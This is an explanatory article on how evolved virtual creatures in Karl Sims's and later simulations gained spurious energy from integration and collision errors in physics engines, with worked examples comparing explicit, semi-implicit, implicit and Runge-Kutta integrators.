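# How evolved virtual creatures gained energy from errors in physics engines

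## Simulated bodies, time steps and the energy balance

Evolved virtual creatures are simulated bodies, usually a few blocks or rods connected by joints, that a computer program breeds over many generations to swim, walk or jump. The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published the best-known ones in 1994. In some of his early runs, the swimmers moved far too fast because they twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the program calculating their motion added up to propulsion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes whose many authors include Sims, describes this gain, which no muscle had supplied, as "free energy".

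A physics engine computes how simulated bodies move under forces, joints and contacts. Its results are approximate, and in most uses small errors do no harm. The errors matter in breeding, because selecting among hundreds of bodies by how far they travel also favors those that gain from the errors.

Each creature is built from a genome, a data structure that encodes its morphology (the number and sizes of its parts and the joints between them) and its controller. The controller is a small network that turns readings from the body into commands for the actuators, the simulated muscles or motors at the joints. A program builds the creature, puts it in simulated water or on simulated ground, and runs the physics engine for some seconds of simulated time. A fitness function scores the result by a measure such as distance covered, average speed or height of jump. The program then copies the genomes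 of the best scorers, recombines some of them, alters a few values at random and tests the offspring. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video with a short commentary, shows creatures produced this way. Sims has also released a reel of "bloopers", creatures that scored well by unexpected means.

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt the system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs, using a commercial engine called MathEngine in place of Sims's own code. Their paper *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes runs of 50 to 100 generations with 300 creatures, in which the top fifth of each generation passed unchanged into the next and tests lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds. Taylor and Massey scored movement but not energy use, so a metre that a creature covered because of an arithmetic error counted as much as a metre that its actuators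 produced.

### One step of the engine

An engine advances the world in jumps. Each jump covers a short interval of simulated time, the time step, which textbooks write as *h*.

At the start of each time step, the engine has the position and velocity of every body part. It adds up the forces it can already calculate, which are gravity, water drag, springs, damping, and the forces from the actuators. A constraint solver then computes the further forces needed to hold the joints together and stop touching bodies from moving into each other. The integrator uses the total force to update each part's velocity and position. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, moves each part with the velocity it had at the start of the step, while semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and moves the part with the new one. After the move, two parts may overlap, or a foot may lie below the ground. The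 engine corrects these penetrations with a spring force that grows with depth, a sudden impulse, or a little added velocity that separates the bodies over the following steps.

Engines start this cycle at different points. MuJoCo, an engine for robotics and related research, detects contacts early in the step and integrates last, according to the *Computation* chapter of its documentation. The rigid-body routine in *All good things come in threes* (2011), a simulation of swimmers built from three beads, follows the same order. The starting point matters little because the steps repeat, but an engine of this kind detects a contact that begins partway through a step only when the next step starts.

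Suppose a foot is 2 cm above the ground and moving down at 1 m/s, and the time step is 0.05 s. The engine finds no contact at the start of the step. Gravity adds 0.49 m/s to the foot's downward speed, semi-implicit Euler moves the foot down by 1.49 × 0.05 = 0.0745 m, and the foot ends the step about 5.5 cm underground. With a step of 0.005 s, the foot would sink no more than about 6 mm before the engine registered the contact. In either case something must lift the foot out, which takes work that no actuator does.

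Joints need the same kind of correction. At each step, the free Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) applies a special force that removes a set share of any gap that has opened at a joint, one fifth by default. ODE also treats each contact as a joint, which typically exists for a single step. According to its user guide, ODE's design favours speed and stability over physical accuracy.

A smaller time step reduces nearly all of these errors but takes more computing time. MuJoCo's developers call the step "perhaps the single most important parameter" under the user's control. If it is too large, the simulation becomes unstable, and if it is too small, the extra computing brings no visible gain. Taylor and Massey generally used 0.05 s. A test of 10 to 50 seconds therefore took 200 to 1,000 steps, and a whole run took roughly 3 million to 30 million, minus those saved by stopping poor performers early.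 A run lasted 4 to 8 hours on a PC of the day. A step ten times smaller would have made it last several days, since almost all the computing goes into the physics. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a later project on the same commercial engine, Sims found that physics took more than 95% of the processor cycles in his system.

Breeding creatures also makes the time step harder to choose. Taylor and Massey had to set theirs before they knew which bodies and movements would evolve. In the three-bead study, the researchers knew the swimmers' bodies in advance, so they could choose a step small enough that the beads never overlapped and every part had time to respond to the changing forces.

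### The energy balance

Bookkeeping can settle whether a movement has a legitimate source. A creature's mechanical energy is its kinetic energy *K* plus its potential energy *P*, and *P* includes both the energy of height and the energy in any stretched or compressed spring. Over any stretch of simulated time,

ΔK + ΔP = W − L + S

where *W* is the work the actuators do and *L* is the energy that the modelled losses remove: drag, friction, damping, impacts that do not bounce back fully. The last term, *S*, is spurious energy, mechanical energy that appears without work by an actuator or any other modelled source. In exact mechanics it is zero. In a simulation *S* is the residual, what remains when the other terms are in place.

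A hypothetical 2 kg hopping creature starts at rest with its centre of mass 0.50 m above the ground. One second later its centre of mass is at 0.60 m and its whole body is moving at 1.5 m/s. Its kinetic energy has risen by ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25 J and its potential energy by 2 × 9.8 × 0.10 = 1.96 J, a total of 4.21 J. If the actuators did 5.0 J of work in that second, and friction and damping removed 1.5 J, the creature should have gained only 3.5 J. The remaining 0.71 J came from the physics engine, and would be enough to raise the creature another 3.6 cm.

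The figure for *W* is the sum, over every step and joint, of the torque multiplied by the angle through which the joint turned. For example, a torque of 4 N·m over 0.02 radians contributes 0.08 J. Torque and speed change within a step, so this sum is also an approximation, and a tiny residual would be weak evidence of an error in the physics engine. Here the residual is a sixth of the energy the body gained, which is harder to attribute to approximation.

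*S* can also be negative. MuJoCo's documentation includes a pendulum mechanism in which energy should stay constant. It diverges quickly under two of the engine's integrators, loses energy under another, and conserves it well under the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. Joints can produce errors of either sign as well. Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues (2026), in *Kamino*, compared current solvers on a motorless linkage of four bars in a closed loop. One solver, XPBD, drained too much energy at the joints; in MuJoCo's GPU version, the springs that keep the loop closed could resonate and add energy. (The comparison served to introduce a solver of their own, which came out best, though they also had to tune one setting of it to trade energy conservation against joint accuracy.)

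Engine errors that add energy are more dangerous than those that remove it, because a creature that loses energy tends to score worse and leave fewer offspring. Sims warned in 1994 that any bug that permits "energy leaks from non-conservation", and even rounding error, would "inevitably be discovered and exploited" by evolving creatures, though he gave no count of runs to support "inevitably".

### Why extra energy is not yet extra speed

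A physics engine can get either energy or momentum wrong while getting the other right. For example, if two 1 kg parts of a creature in empty space move in opposite directions at 2 m/s, their kinetic energy is 4 J and their total momentum is zero. If an error in the engine doubles both speeds, the energy rises to 16 J, of which 12 J is spurious, but the momentum is still zero. The creature's parts move faster, but its centre of mass stays in place.

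Forces between the parts of a body come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cannot shift its centre of mass. A swimmer needs the water to push it. Taylor and Massey modelled the water as a drag force on each body part, proportional to the square of the part's speed at right angles to its long axis. Suppose a limb sweeps 0.2 m backward at 2 m/s and returns at 1 m/s while the body stays nearly still. If the drag is *k* times the speed squared, the backward sweep pushes the creature forward with an impulse of 4*k* × 0.1 s = 0.4*k*, and the return pushes it back with *k* × 0.2 s = 0.2*k*. The creature gains 0.2*k* every 0.3 s. If spurious energy doubles both limb speeds, it gains 0.4*k* every 0.15 s, which is four times the average thrust. The drag still follows its rule, and the creature's momentum still changes by exactly the impulse from the water, so the error is only in the energy balance.

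In Sims's water, drag was proportional to speed, not to its square, so the same fast-and-slow stroke would yield 0.2*k* in each direction and no net thrust. His swimmers also had to do something else, such as turn a limb edge-on for the return stroke.

A creature can also move if the engine breaks momentum balance directly. Suppose two 1 kg parts at rest overlap, and the engine pushes one away with an impulse of 1 N·s but gives the other only 0.5 N·s in the opposite direction. The pair now has a momentum of 0.5 kg·m/s and drifts at 0.25 m/s with nothing to push against. This spurious momentum usually brings spurious energy with it, but not always. If an error reversed a 1 kg ball in mid-air, from 3 m/s rightward to 3 m/s leftward, its kinetic energy would not change, so an energy check would not detect the impossible motion.

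Careful tests therefore score momentum and energy separately. In *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated 3D scenes, total momentum in a collision may drift by at most 5% of its initial value, and an elastic collision must keep at least 95% of its kinetic energy. For soft bodies and fluids, where overall conservation is hard to define, one requirement is that energy only decreases. That rule suits passive objects, but a creature with actuators routinely gains energy legitimately, so a test of it has to include the actuators' work, *W*.

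### Energy that has a source

Some of the strangest evolved movements gained no energy from errors in the engine. When Sims first bred creatures to move over land, he scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the population became tall and rigid, and the creatures fell over, some turning somersaults to keep going. A uniform pole 2 m high that topples about its foot hits the ground with its tip moving at 7.7 m/s, and all of that motion comes from potential energy, 9.8 J for each kilogram. The program supplied this energy by standing the pole upright, but the energy balance begins when the simulation starts, and from then on *S* is zero. Sims solved the problem without making the engine more accurate, by letting each body settle before its movement began to count.

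Peter Krcah later had a related problem while breeding jumpers on a different simulator. He first scored the height of the centre of gravity, and static towers sometimes won. He then scored how far the block that began lowest got from the ground, and some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. Taylor and Massey saw swimmers that started out folded and unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass and raised the score without any real swimming. In all these cases the physics can be sound while the fitness function measures the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues list the falling creatures with other cases of badly specified fitness functions, and the twitching swimmers under a separate heading for bugs.

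Stored elastic energy can also mislead an observer. Suppose an actuator spends a second compressing a spring of stiffness 600 N/m by 0.10 m. The spring now holds ½ × 600 × 0.10² = 3 J, which the actuator supplied at an average of 3 W. If the spring releases this energy in 0.05 s, it delivers an average of 60 W and can throw a 2 kg creature about 15 cm into the air. The jump looks far too strong for the actuator because the power is twenty times what the actuator produced, but the energy is the same 3 J. The speed of the release is therefore not evidence of an engine error, but it would be an error if the spring returned 3.3 J.

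The boundary is less obvious when the model itself creates energy. MuJoCo lets a user describe damping with a polynomial in the velocity, and badly chosen coefficients make the damper push in the direction of motion, which adds mechanical energy. The engine does not check for this, and the documentation leaves the check to the user. In the balance, such a damper appears as a negative loss, and *S* stays at zero because the engine correctly computed what the user specified. The added energy is still unphysical, and a smaller time step will not remove it because the error is in the model.

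## Vibrating limbs and errors of numerical integration

### Sims's twitching swimmers

Sims's physics engine at first used "a simple Euler method", which worked well for typical motion. In faster motion, integration errors could accumulate, and his twitching swimmers benefited from them. After a patch, later populations evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Sims's first-hand account of the swimmers, in Lehman and colleagues, is only a few sentences long and appeared 24 years after he published the creatures.

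Lehman and colleagues don't report the time step, any speeds or the number of runs. They also don't specify which form of Euler method Sims used or which force in the simulation the errors came from. Any fuller explanation has to be derived, and more than one mechanism fits their account.

The system that Sims described in print in 1994 used a different integrator, the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. It calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error from the results, and shortens the step when the error is too large. Sims typically needed between one and five steps for each video frame of 1/30 s, so his time step was typically between about 1/150 and 1/30 s. He may have replaced the Euler method to stop the twitching, as the words "first used" in the 2018 account suggest, but neither he nor his co-authors say that this was the patch. A shorter step or a limit on the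 speed of limbs might also have stopped the twitching.

Fast motion makes a simulation with a fixed step less accurate, but an engine with an adaptive step takes more and shorter steps, so the simulation takes longer instead. Sims ran his tests in parallel on 32 processors and started each new generation before the slowest tests had finished, leaving those creatures out of that round of breeding. A creature whose limbs forced the engine into very short steps was more likely to be left out. This rule would have selected against twitching even if some error remained, though Sims introduced it only to keep his processors busy.

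Sims's scoring may have favoured the errors. In the published swimming test, he turned gravity off and scored the distance the centre of mass covered per unit of time. He gave extra weight to speed near the end, so that a creature could not win with one push at the start. An error that builds up during a test is largest at the end, so if the early version scored creatures the same way, it rewarded this kind of gain most.

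### How explicit Euler feeds an oscillation

A small body part in Sims's creatures could swing back and forth against two kinds of springy force. A joint pushed back like a spring when it bent past its limit. A controller could also connect a joint's angle sensor directly to its muscle, so that the muscle pulled the joint back harder the further it had turned.

Let the part have mass *m*, displacement *x* from its rest position and velocity *v*, and let ω be its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. One step of explicit Euler gives

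x′ = x + hv
v′ = v − hω²x

The energy of the swing is E = ½m(v² + ω²x²). With the new values it becomes

E′ = ½m[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + ω²h²)E

because the cross terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel. Each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the part is in its swing. There are 1/h steps in a second, so the energy grows at a rate of about ω²h.

On a graph of *x* against *v*/ω, the true motion follows a circle whose radius increases with the energy. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent to the circle, so each step ends slightly farther out, at a higher energy.

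Nobody has published the time step of Sims's Euler version, but 1/300 s is a reasonable guess. An Euler step calculates the forces once and a Fehlberg step six times, so one to five Fehlberg steps per frame take about as much computation as 6 to 30 Euler steps. A time step of 1/300 s gives ten Euler steps per frame. With that time step, a part swinging once a second gains 0.044% of its energy per step, or 14% in a second. A part swinging five times a second gains 1.1% per step and has 26 times its initial energy after one second. At ten swings a second, the energy would grow about 390,000-fold in a second, so a joint limit or drag would stop the growth long before then.

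Drag from water hides the error in slow swings. If drag adds a term −γv to the limb's acceleration, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by roughly 1 − hγ + ω²h² per step. With γ = 1 per second, exact mechanics leaves a swing with 37% of its energy after one second. The simulated 1 Hz swing keeps 42%, a difference too small to see on a screen. The 5 Hz swing should also fall to 37%, but its energy grows nearly tenfold. Drag and the numerical error balance where ω²h equals γ, at 2.8 swings a second. Below that frequency the creature looks normal, and above it the limb gains energy. This matches what Lehman and colleagues report about typical and faster motion.

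Small parts gain energy faster under the same formula. For a spring of stiffness *k*, ω² = k/m, so the energy grows at a rate of hk/m. Halving every side of a part cuts its mass to an eighth, so it gains energy eight times as fast. Drag per unit of mass only doubles, because the surface falls to a quarter. Sims also set the strength of each muscle by the cross-section of the parts it joined. Mass falls faster than cross-section as parts shrink, so smaller parts had stronger muscles for their mass.

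Multiplying a limb's energy by 26 makes its swing about five times wider. Because drag in Sims's water is proportional to speed, the push from a stroke equals the drag coefficient times the distance the limb sweeps. A creature that turns the limb edge-on for the return stroke therefore gets about five times the push and, because its body meets the same kind of drag, settles at about five times the speed.

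Errors grow this way only if the force on a limb depends on the limb's position or velocity, as spring and drag forces do. If a muscle instead pushes left and right at fixed times, whatever the limb is doing, explicit Euler adds up the pushes almost correctly, and the error in one step does not enlarge the error in the next.

### Drag on a small part

Take a part that moves through water with no muscle acting. The drag is −cv, where *c* is the drag coefficient, and in reality the part slows smoothly to rest. Explicit Euler computes

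v′ = (1 − hc/m)v

If hc/m is 0.5, the part loses half its speed in one step, which is somewhat too much but harmless. If hc/m is 1.5, each step multiplies the part's velocity by −0.5, so the simulated drag reverses the part's direction every time while slowing it down. If hc/m exceeds 2, the part still reverses at every step but speeds up. At 2.2 the factor is −1.2, and a part that starts at 1 cm/s reaches 2.4 m/s after 30 steps (a tenth of a second), although the water should have stopped it.

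Drag in Sims's engine was proportional to surface area, while mass is proportional to volume. The ratio c/m therefore rises as a part shrinks, in inverse proportion to its length. A thin plate can have as high a ratio as a small cube, because the area of its face sets the drag and, for a given area, its mass depends only on its thickness.

A muscle can exploit the error even before the part becomes unstable. Suppose hc/m is 1.8, so that the undriven part reverses and slows by a fifth at each step. Let a muscle of constant strength *F* switch direction at every step. The muscle's reversals then coincide with the part's, and the speed builds up to 9F/c. In reality, *F* can never drive the part faster than F/c, the speed at which drag balances the push. With such rapid switching the part would reach only about 0.72F/c, so the simulated part moves nearly thirteen times too fast. Sims's engine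 allowed this timing because it updated the controller twice for every physics step.

This closely resembles the quick twitching of small parts in the 2018 account, but it would require very thin parts. If a 40 cm cube has a c/m of 1 per second, then at a step of 1/300 s a part becomes unstable only when it is thinner than 0.67 mm. With ten times the drag, the limit is still only 6.7 mm. The mechanism is plausible if Sims's simulated water was thick, his Euler step was long, or his genomes could produce very thin plates. The spring mechanism requires none of these conditions, and its gradual gain fits the word "accumulate" better than a sudden blow-up does. On balance, the spring mechanism is the likelier cause, provided that Sims's "simple Euler method" was explicit.

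### What other integrators do with the same motion

That condition matters because programmers use the name Euler for more than one method. MuJoCo's Euler option is semi-implicit. This method changes only the first line of the equations for the swinging part, which becomes x′ = x + hv′. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler because its developers consider the semi-implicit form "strictly better" and standard in physics simulation.

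For a spring, semi-implicit Euler keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant from step to step. The true energy has no third term, so it varies, but it differs from that quantity by at most a fraction of about ωh/2. At 5 Hz with a time step of 1/300 s, the energy rises and falls by about 5% during each swing but does not grow, however long the test lasts.

The guarantee holds only while ωh is below 2. Just past that limit, at ωh = 2.1, each step makes the swing nearly 1.9 times larger. MuJoCo's documentation gives the same limit as h ≲ 2/ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the model. With a time step of 1/300 s, the limit is about 95 swings a second, which is faster than most limbs swing but not faster than a very stiff spring can vibrate. With the 0.05 s step that Taylor and Massey used, it would be only 6.4. Semi-implicit integration doesn't make drag more stable,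 since the engine normally calculates drag from the old velocity and gets the same factor, 1 − hc/m. If Sims's integrator was already semi-implicit, a swinging limb can't explain the energy gain unless its spring was very stiff, and drag becomes the better candidate.

When ωh is small, each step of the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method removes about (ωh)⁶/72 of the energy of a swing, where ω is the angular frequency and h is the time step. A 5 Hz swing loses a few parts per million of its energy per second with a time step of 1/300 s, and 38% per second with a step of 1/30 s. The method becomes unstable for springs when ωh exceeds about 2.83, and for drag when hc/m exceeds about 2.79, where c is the drag coefficient and m is the mass.

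Fehlberg's variant has slightly different coefficients, which reverse the sign of the energy error. Its fourth-order formula increases a swing's energy by a fraction of about (ωh)⁶/187 per step. At 5 Hz and a step of 1/150 s, the shortest in Sims's usual range, the gain is under 0.01% per second. An evolved creature could in principle exploit it, but it would hardly change the score in a ten-second test.

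Implicit Euler calculates the forces from the velocity and position at the end of the step. Since those are still unknown, the engine has to solve an equation to find them. On a spring, each step divides the energy by 1 + (ωh)², the same factor by which the explicit method multiplies it. Under drag, the new velocity is v/(1 + hc/m), so it always shrinks and never changes sign.

The table compares the methods at a step of 1/300 s. The last column gives the factor by which one step multiplies the speed of a part with hc/m = 2.5. The exact factor is 0.08.

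| Integrator | Energy of a 1 Hz swing after 1 s | Energy of a 5 Hz swing after 1 s | Speed factor under strong drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 114% | about 2,600% | −1.50 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 99–101% | 95–106% | −1.50 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Implicit Euler | 88% | 4% | 0.29 |

Implicit Euler removes the incentive to twitch, but it also damps useful motion. A creature with springy legs that bounce five times a second would lose nearly all its stored energy in a second, so breeding in such an engine would select against a sound way of running.

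Many engines therefore make only part of the calculation implicit. MuJoCo's "implicit-in-velocity" integrators treat drag and damping implicitly and leave springs explicit. Its developers recommend this approach for systems in which velocity-dependent forces cause instability, such as multi-joint pendulums, tumbling bodies, and systems with lift, drag or heavy damping. An evolved swimmer, with its jointed limbs and simulated water, resembles several of these at once. For systems that nearly conserve energy, the developers prefer Runge-Kutta, which they found better than single-step methods even when those ran at a quarter of the time step to equalize the computation. When velocity-dependent forces are large, however, an implicit single-step method can be much more stable than Runge-Kutta.

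### Fast-spinning bodies

Rotation produces a similar error. A badly thrown rugby ball wobbles in flight, although almost nothing twists it. Its mass is not spread evenly in all directions, so its spin axis and angular momentum point in different directions, and the axis circles around the angular momentum. Seen from the ball, the wobble seems to come from a torque, called the gyroscopic torque. This torque acts at right angles to the spin, so it does no work. If an engine calculates it at the start of the step and holds it constant until the end, the engine makes the tangent error again, and the energy rises.

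Suppose a rod has a moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation) of 0.01 kg·m² about its length and 0.10 kg·m² about any axis across it. It spins about its length at 30 rad/s and wobbles about an axis across it at 5 rad/s, so its kinetic energy is 4.5 J from the spin and 1.25 J from the wobble. In the rod's frame, the wobble axis rotates at (1 − 0.01/0.10) × 30 = 27 rad/s. Explicit integration with a time step of 1/300 s multiplies the wobble energy by 1 + (27/300)² at each step, which is 11-fold in a second. The wobble energy is then 14 J, and the total has risen from 5.75 J to about 18.6 J. The angular momentum has also nearly tripled, although no external torque acts on the rod.

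The strength of the effect depends on the body's shape. A sphere has the same moment of inertia about every axis, so its wobble does not circle and it gains no energy. In a long thin rod or a flat disc, the wobble circles nearly as fast as the body spins.

MuJoCo's developers had to deal with this error several times in 2026. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), a version released in April integrated the rotation of free bodies with a midpoint rule, which conserved kinetic energy to machine precision as long as no external torque acted. The rule treated outside forces as constant during a step, which caused energy gain when a body touched something or moved through a fluid, the conditions in which evolved creatures live. The developers restricted the rule in May and replaced it in July with an implicit treatment that works in contact and in fluids. Spinning free bodies no longer gain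 energy, but tumbling ones now lose a little.

The July repair covers only bodies without joints. For jointed mechanisms, the integrator that MuJoCo recommends for general use still treats the related terms explicitly, and these are large when limbs rotate quickly. It is one of the two integrators under which MuJoCo's example pendulum diverges. For such mechanisms, MuJoCo's documentation recommends its slower, fully velocity-implicit integrator or Runge-Kutta. Evolved creatures nearly always have joints, so they could still exploit this error, but it is unclear whether any has. Sims's swimmers twitched, and the account does not mention spinning.

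### What engines use now

Explicit Euler has largely disappeared from current physics engines, though some still offer it. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II* lists it among the integrators of ArtiSynth, a toolkit for simulating muscles and skeletons, with the warning "Unstable for stiff systems". ArtiSynth's default is an implicit method, constrained backward Euler, according to its overview. The robotics engine DART uses semi-implicit Euler by default and solves the constraints after updating velocities and before updating positions. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* warns that when a simulation "explodes", jitters or drifts, the cause is often numerical and not a bug in the controller.

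MuJoCo now has five integrators. Its developers recommend `implicitfast` for most models and keep Euler for compatibility with older ones. According to the release note that introduced `implicitfast`, which the package-tracking site PyUp reproduces, it would become the default in a future version. Until that change, users who did not choose an integrator got a different one, so readers of older experiments should check the setting rather than assume `implicitfast`.

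The choice of integrator matters for swimmers because MuJoCo's Euler option treats joint damping implicitly but not water drag, so a small enough part can still reach the factor of −1.5 in the table. The `implicitfast` option also treats the drag implicitly. In September 2026 the developers added a fifth integrator, `discrete`, which also treats spring stiffness implicitly and so removes the 2/ω limit for springs. They describe it as new and subject to change, and it damps springs slightly more than `implicitfast` does.

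Newton, an open-source engine maintained by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, lets the user choose among several solvers. Its documentation lists implicit solvers, semi-implicit ones, and a MuJoCo solver that offers explicit, semi-implicit and implicit integration. The documentation is inconsistent about the solver named after Featherstone, the roboticist whose method for jointed bodies Sims also used. The summary table lists it as explicit, but the solver's description has it using symplectic Euler, another name for semi-implicit integration. By the arithmetic above, the energy of a 5 Hz swing after one second would differ by a factor of 26 between the two methods.

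In NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim, the default engine is still the company's older PhysX, and Newton is an alternative, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*. Sample code in the same documentation sets up Newton's MuJoCo solver with a step of 0.002 s and the `implicit` integrator; the other choices are `euler`, `rk4` and `implicitfast`. For robot training, Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* describes the MuJoCo solver as the primary and validated one. PhysX and Bullet, an open-source engine common in games and robotics research, are usually classed as semi-implicit, but that label doesn't specify how an engine handles drag or spin.

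Evolution Gym (EvoGym) is a benchmark for evolved bodies, with 32 tasks in which algorithms design both the body and the controller of a soft robot. Each robot is a two-dimensional grid of square cells, which the engine turns into point masses joined by springs. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) describes the integrator as "symplectic RK-4". The phrase is unusual because the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method is not symplectic. That method slowly loses energy, whereas a symplectic method keeps the energy error within bounds, but either would be far safer than explicit Euler.

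EvoGym's engine takes 1,500 steps per simulated second, but the controller can change its commands only 50 times, so it cannot reverse an actuator at every physics step as Sims's controllers could. The fastest rhythm it can command is 25 cycles a second, at which ωh is about 0.10, the same as for a 5 Hz swing at 1/300 s. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrates such a motion almost perfectly. Bhatia and colleagues also slow the actuators down by having each command move an actuator only part of the way to its new length, which favours longer, smoother movements over short, abrupt ones.

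However, the springs inside a soft robot can vibrate much faster than its controller, so their safety margin is smaller. When a spring stretches or shrinks by more than 25%, the engine moves the masses at its ends to reduce the strain. It also calculates the contact forces once before each step and holds them constant until the step ends, because calculating them takes a lot of computation. MuJoCo's midpoint rule also held outside forces constant during each step, and it gained energy in contacts. At 1,500 steps a second the resulting error should be small, but it is not zero, and how much energy a contact returns depends on the stiffness of the contact spring as well as on the integrator.

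## Collisions that return more energy than they receive

Sims also bred creatures to jump, and some got off the ground by hitting parts of their own bodies together. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, trace this to a bug in the code for collision detection and response. When a creature brought the corners of two body parts together "in a certain way", the bug threw it into the air like an impossibly strong grasshopper. Sims patched this bug too. Lehman and colleagues don't say how high the creatures jumped or what the faulty code computed.

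Such an error could earn a creature a high score in Sims's published jumping test, which measured the greatest height, or sometimes the average height, of the creature's lowest part. A jumper scored by greatest height needed only one faulty collision, whereas a twitching swimmer had to gain energy throughout its test. The jumper's controller could also react to the strike, because the contact sensors on each body part responded to the creature's own limbs just as they did to the ground.

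As in the water, the forces between a creature's own parts cancel, so a creature that strikes itself can rise only by pushing against something outside its body. Suppose a creature has two 1 kg parts, one on top of the other, with the lower one on the ground, and the engine wrongly pushes them apart with an impulse of 2 N·s. The upper part rises at 2 m/s. The ground pushes up on the lower part with 2 N·s, which keeps it from moving down and gives the creature its upward momentum. Once the joint pulls the lower part along, both rise at 1 m/s and the centre of mass climbs 5 cm. The ground's push accounts for this momentum, but the energy comes from the engine's error.

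The jump would look the same if the engine pushed the upper part up but never pushed the lower part down. This error would violate conservation of momentum as well as energy, and it would also propel creatures in mid-air. Lehman and colleagues' wording suggests that the creatures started on the ground, where either error could launch them. Their account therefore supports an energy error but doesn't establish whether Sims's engine also violated conservation of momentum.

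Errors are likely at corners, where the engine has to choose which way to push. Suppose the corner of one limb has entered another limb and lies 1 cm from its side face and 20 cm from its end face. The engine should push the corner out through the side, which is the shortest way. A contact spring of stiffness 15,000 N/m would store 0.75 J at a depth of 1 cm. If the engine chose the end face instead, the same spring would store 300 J, enough to lift a 10 kg creature 3 m. This is a guess about Sims's bug, but it would explain both the grasshopper jumps and the need to strike in a particular way.

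### The creatures with paddles

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles gives a second report of self-striking creatures in *The Power of Simulation*. She writes that in some of Sims's runs creatures "developed appendages like paddles and moved by hitting themselves" with them, and she blames a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum. The essay seems to have appeared in *Critical Inquiry* in autumn 1999 as "Simulated Narratives", which has the same subtitle in Hayles's list of publications.

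The report is second-hand, and Hayles gives no source for the sentence about paddles. She follows it with Sims's warning about bugs, but he warns about energy leaks and mentions neither momentum nor paddles. In her first note she thanks Nicholas Gessler, who had obtained the videotape from Sims, for showing it to her and for many of the essay's ideas, so she may have heard the story from him. The story may be a retelling of the jumping case, with the corners turned into paddles and the jump into locomotion, or it may describe a separate bug that Sims left out of the 2018 account.

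If Hayles named the right law, the mechanism would differ from a simple energy leak. Suppose a creature has a 5 kg body, a 0.5 kg paddle and nothing to push against. A muscle swings the paddle left at 2 m/s, and the recoil moves the body right at 0.2 m/s, so the total momentum is zero. If they then collide without bouncing, both should stop. But if the engine stops the paddle without applying the opposite impulse to the body, the body keeps moving at 0.2 m/s and the creature has gained 1 kg·m/s of momentum. Every further stroke adds the same amount, and after ten strokes the creature drifts at 1.8 m/s.

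An energy check would miss the first of these strikes because the kinetic energy falls from 1.1 J to 0.1 J, which looks like an ordinary impact with losses. The faulty collisions add energy only after six strokes, when the creature is already traveling faster than 1 m/s. The case is less clear on land or in water, because friction or drag could supply momentum to a creature that gained only energy.

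### Contact springs and the timing of an impact

Physics engines separate overlapping bodies with springs, impulses or added velocity, and each method can add energy. In the master's thesis *Evolution of Legged Locomotion*, Arnold (1997) compared the methods then available and found none completely satisfactory when a body touches the ground at several points at once.

The spring method, also called the penalty method, is the simplest to program. In exact mechanics, a contact spring returns all the energy it absorbs, but a simulation engine reacts late, and Arnold notes that the resulting force may be unreasonably large and cause "jumps".

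In one example, a 1 kg ball moves down at 1 m/s towards a surface with a contact spring of 15,000 N/m. The simulation has no gravity and uses semi-implicit Euler with a time step of 0.01 s, so the ball moves 10 mm per step before contact. One step begins with the ball 1 mm above the surface.

1. The engine finds no contact, and the ball ends the step 9 mm below the surface, still moving at 1 m/s.
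2. The spring force is 15,000 × 0.009 = 135 N, which changes the velocity by 1.35 m/s in one step. The ball now moves up at 0.35 m/s and reaches a depth of 5.5 mm.
3. The force is 82.5 N and adds 0.825 m/s. The ball moves up at 1.175 m/s and leaves the surface.

The ball's kinetic energy has risen by 38%. The gain comes from the first step, in which the ball sank 9 mm without resistance. A real spring would have stopped it after 8.2 mm. At 9 mm the spring holds 0.61 J, although the ball arrived with only 0.5 J and still has all of it. The later steps remove part of this surplus.

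If the step begins with the ball 5 mm above the surface, the ball sinks to a depth of 5 mm, then 7.5 mm, and leaves at 0.875 m/s with 23% less energy than it had before the impact. The two impacts differ only in when the ball reaches the surface within a step.

| Height at the start of the step | Speed after the impact | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.250 m/s | +56% |
| 1 mm | 1.175 m/s | +38% |
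| 3 mm | 1.025 m/s | +5% |
| 5 mm | 0.875 m/s | −23% |
| 6 mm | 0.800 m/s | −36% |
| 8 mm | 1.025 m/s | +5% |
| 9 mm | 1.138 m/s | +29% |

If impacts fell at random times, slightly more than half would gain energy, and the average gain would be about 7%. But if a creature has a steady gait and its stride lasts a whole number of time steps, every footfall comes at the same point in a time step, and the creature can gain the 38% each time.

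The time step in this example is stable for semi-implicit Euler, since ωh is 1.22 and the limit is 2. But stability only guarantees that the motion of a spring in permanent contact stays bounded. The exact contact here would last about 26 ms, or 2.6 steps, which is too few to simulate it accurately.

The quantity that semi-implicit Euler preserves gives the size of the error. Let *a* = kh²/m, which is 1.5 here. Let *s* be the fraction of the entry step's movement that lies below the surface, and *r* the fraction of the exit step's movement that lies above it. Then

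energy after / energy before = [1 − a·s(1 − s)] / [1 − a·r(1 − r)]

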